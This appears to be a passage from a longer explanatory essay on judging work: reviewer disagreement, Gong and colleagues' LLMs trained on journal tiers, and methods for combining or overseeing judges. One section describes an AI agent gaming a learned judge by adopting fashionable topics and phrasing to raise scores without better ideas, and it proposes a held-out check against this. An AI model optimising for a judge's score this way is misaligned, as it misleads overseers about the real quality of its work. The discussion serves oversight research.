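Academic peer review is a good place to look for noise, because several experts often judge the same paper. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average agreement between reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

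*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Two reviewers who each recommend half of all papers would agree on 50 percent of them by chance. With a kappa of 0.17, they would agree on about 59 percent. The studies with more manuscripts tended to report less agreement, so the small studies may have made peer review look more reliable than it is.

Kappa can also understate how much reviewers agree. If two reviewers each recommend 90 percent of papers, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, so agreeing on 85 percent gives them a kappa of only 0.17. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* makes this kind of objection. Using a different version of kappa, it found that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject. Their recommendations had no association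 with how often other researchers later cited the papers.

### Models trained on where papers appeared

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that reviewers' decisions can be useful for training, even though reviewers agree so little. They trained language models on the record of which journals had published which research, without giving the models any written account of what makes research good.

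The study covered eight fields: psychology, economics, communication, sociology, political science, management, business and finance, and public administration. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A separate language model condensed each article into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out its results, authors and journal. Training used about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field, each labelled with its journal's tier. The trained models then predicted the tiers of new pitches from articles published after June 2025. The test had equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

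The best of the trained models in each field was right 85.5 percent of the time in psychology, 69.5 percent in economics, 59.2 percent in management, 55.5 percent in business and finance, and 55.0 percent in public administration. Accuracy in the other three fields was between 55.0 and 85.5 percent.

Gong and colleagues also tested people, but only in management. They had 48 journal editors and editorial board members rate eight pitches each, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers rate about 15 each.

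| Judges of the management pitches | Correct |
|---|---|
| 11 general models, on average | 31.1% |
| Best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four trained models | 55.0–59.2% |

The editors' agreement on which tier a pitch belonged in was barely above chance (kappa 0.047). They agreed better on the order of the pitches (Krippendorff's alpha 0.307, counting near misses as partial agreement). So they had a rough shared sense of which pitches were better, but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Editors who were more confident, or who knew the topic better, were no more accurate.

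A model can learn from noisy decisions because it is trained on thousands of them. Suppose one kind of pitch ends up in upper-tier journals 60 percent of the time and another kind 40 percent. Someone who had seen five of each would struggle to notice the difference. Among 1,000 of each, the counts would be about 600 and 400, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. The journal tier a paper reaches also reflects more than one reviewer's opinion, since authors choose where to submit and editors weigh several reports.

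The models also had a chance to learn from many cases with immediate, clear feedback, which Kahneman and Klein say experts need. Editors mainly see submissions to their own journals and had no practice on this test, while the management models had trained on 4,479 labelled examples.

### What the trained models may have learned

In the example with the two kinds of pitch, even a perfect model would be right about only 60 percent of individual papers, because the answers in the test are as noisy as those in training. An accuracy of 85.5 percent is therefore surprising if the tiers mainly record quality, which reviewers barely agree on. It suggests that something in a short pitch nearly determines where a psychology article appears.

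A model could be picking up on the kind of article. Several journals in the psychology benchmark mostly publish reviews, and a pitch for a review reads differently from one for an experiment. Some of the sociology journals covered tourism and hospitality, and the "limited" tier was partly for journals that didn't fit the field, so a model could learn to mark down sociology pitches on those topics. Gong and colleagues set such journals aside in separate checks but kept them in the main benchmark.

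The pitches also included more about method than the description of the study suggests. Two examples in the supplement still name the research design, such as a "three-wave dyadic survey". When Gong and colleagues cut the management pitches to 40 to 60 words, the largest trained model's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, so it wasn't relying mainly on such details. But a smaller model's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent.

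Surface cues could be enough even though models without the special training did no better than chance, contrary to what Gong and colleagues argue. A general model may know which journals are famous without knowing that pitches about hotels count as "limited" in this benchmark. A more convincing check would compare pitches on the same topic. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trains a similar judge on citation counts instead of journal tiers, includes 245 test pairs matched by topic for this reason. However, papers in famous journals get more citations, so citation counts also partly reflect a journal's fame.

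General models also did much better when asked which of two management pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a trained version of GPT-4.1 and 76.0 percent for GPT-4.1 without that training. On the four-tier test, six of the 11 general models never used the lowest tier. Much of the benefit of training therefore came from learning where to draw the lines between tiers, which is closer to correcting a judge's bias than to improving the judge's ability to tell better pitches from worse ones.

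The remaining difference may still matter. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested general models on finance and accounting papers. The models' scores for correctness predicted which papers journals would publish, but their scores for originality and significance did not, even though editors describe importance as decisive.

Reasoning in words did not help with Gong and colleagues' task either. They trained one management model to reason step by step and rewarded it for correct answers, but it scored only 40.3 percent. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse across all eight fields when it reasoned at length than when it answered immediately. These results fit the idea that the standard is hard to articulate, though the researchers tried only one way of training a model to reason.

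The standard also changes over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the new pitches, compared with 58.3 percent for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. The older-data model rated about 50 percent more pitches "exceptional" than it should have, apparently because top journals had become harder to get into.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journal tier is only a stand-in for quality, and they warn that the models may inherit a preference for incremental work over new ideas. Their test can't detect this because its answers come from the same journals. If journals undervalue a new approach, a model that also rates it too low gets a higher score. The comparison with the editors has the same weakness, because an editor who recognised a brilliant idea in a minor journal would have been marked wrong.

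### When an agent writes for the judge

Gong and colleagues suggest that judges like theirs could help decide which AI-generated ideas deserve further work by sorting submissions and leaving the uncertain ones to people. The trained models' confidence was useful for this, since they were right an average of 94.6 percent of the time on the 10 percent of pitches they were most confident about.

That figure comes from pitches for studies that were already published, and nobody had written those pitches to get a high rating from the model. Pitches that an agent writes for the model to judge could be very different. If the agent writes many and submits only the one with the highest rating, that rating may well be one of the model's mistakes, as in the example with 1,000 market reports.

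The training data make some of these mistakes likely. Every article in the data had passed some journal's review, so the judge was not trained on ideas that were impossible to test or that rested on a simple error. Even its lowest category consists of studies good enough to publish somewhere. The pitches also leave out the results, so an agent's score would not suffer if it proposed a fashionable study that could never work. If developers trained the agent on the judge's scores, it might learn the topics and phrasing of top journals much faster than it learned to produce good ideas. Nobody in the study tried this, so how quickly it would happen is unknown.

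An overseer who uses such a judge should withhold some practitioners' verdicts from both the judge's training and the agent, and compare those verdicts with the judge's scores on the pitches it rates highest. If practitioners' opinion of those pitches stops rising while the scores keep going up, further training on the scores is probably teaching the agent to get higher scores without writing better pitches.

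### Combining judges who each see a part

Averaging several judges' verdicts removes noise if their errors are independent. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, the majority verdict would be right 78 percent of the time with three judges and 90 percent with nine. But people who trained together tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging any number of judges still leaves at least 30 percent of one judge's error variance.

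Asking several similar models has limited benefit for an overseer. Combining two of the trained models raised accuracy on the management pitches by only 1.6 percentage points over the best single model, and in most of the other fields it didn't help. A person and a model are less likely to make the same mistakes. On the 89 pitches where the editors' vote had a clear winner, at least one of the two, the editors or the combined models, was right 77.5 percent of the time, but an overseer could reach that accuracy only by knowing which to believe in each case.

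Another option is to give better judges more weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that any method that ignores experts' performance assumes that differences in performance are random and don't persist. Researchers can test this assumption by asking experts questions with known answers and weighting each expert by how well they do. In 26 of 33 studies, these weights worked better than equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them.

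When there are no known answers, the overseer can estimate each judge's competence from how often she agrees with the others. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* demonstrates this with elbow X-rays. The method works if there is one right answer that all the judges are trying to find. If most of them share a mistake, the method gives the least weight to the judge who avoids it.

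Sometimes nobody can judge the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a method for specialists who can only rule answers out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't heart disease. For a question with *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty, the method picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in her field. If she says no, that rules out one answer.

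An AI system that gives a wrong answer will hit the ruled-out option once in every *K* − 1 times on average. So if *q* is the share of these cases in which the system avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy *A* is

*A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)*

Suppose there are four specialties and the system picks the ruled-out answer in 10 percent of cases. Then *q* is 0.9, and we can calculate the system's accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent, without anyone having to know the right answer to any question.

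This takes many more verdicts, because each one carries less information. To match the precision of *n* ordinary answers, the overseer needs (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n* verdicts, which is about 390 instead of 100 in this example. With 16 specialties and a system that is right 20 percent of the time, the number rises to 7,100.

In a test with medical abstracts, the accuracy estimated from ruled-out answers alone was 68.8 percent, close to the 70.4 percent from ordinary labels. But the researchers produced the labels from answer keys, without specialists, so none of the labels were wrong. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies the effect of those mistakes. With four specialties and a system that is right 90 percent of the time, if 2 percent of the ruled-out answers were actually correct, the system would appear to be right only about 85 percent of the time.

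The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a legal memo doesn't have. The purchasing manager could still use the idea by asking a tax lawyer and a contract lawyer to each look for faults in their own area. Their objections would be valuable, but if neither objects, the memo could still answer the wrong question, since neither was judging the memo as a whole.

### When to average, when to argue and when to choose

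An overseer can learn how to handle disagreement between judges by having each judge score some of the work twice. If two scores from the same judge differ as much as scores from two different judges, most of the disagreement is noise. In that case, averaging more readings would help, and asking the judges to defend their scores would achieve little.

Judges may be consistent and rank the work in the same order but place the boundaries between grades differently, as Gong and colleagues' editors did to some extent. In that case, they need to agree on a few examples of each grade, or the overseer can ask them only which of two pieces is better.

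Averaging judges' scores is a mistake when one judge has noticed something the others missed. If four lawyers score a termination memo 8 out of 10 and the fifth scores it 2 because she noticed that the client kept ordering after the breach, the average is 6.8, and the memo might pass. The fifth lawyer should explain her score, and the others should then score the memo again. All five should write down their verdicts before they talk, or they may defer to whoever is most senior, as Lamont's panellists often deferred to whoever knew the field best. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, warn against forcing a consensus or relying on a single expert.

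Klein's premortem is one way to bring out such objections. The members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and take two minutes to write down why. Each then reads out a reason, starting with the leader. Lawyers could do the same with a memo by imagining that the supplier had sued and won. The method depends on people recognising a good reason when they hear one, and lawyers are more likely to do that than the evaluators who had three minutes to check a persuasive answer about a long story.

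Some disagreements remain even then. Suppose half of the lawyers consistently prefer memos that set out every risk, the other half consistently prefer a blunt recommendation, and neither changes its mind after hearing the other's reasons. They don't share a standard for this part of the work. A model trained on all their verdicts would learn a compromise, and it might give its highest scores to memos that neither half would sign. More judges or better training wouldn't fix this, because there is no single right answer to find. The client has to say which kind of memo it wants, and the overseer should then use only the verdicts of lawyers who judge by that standard.
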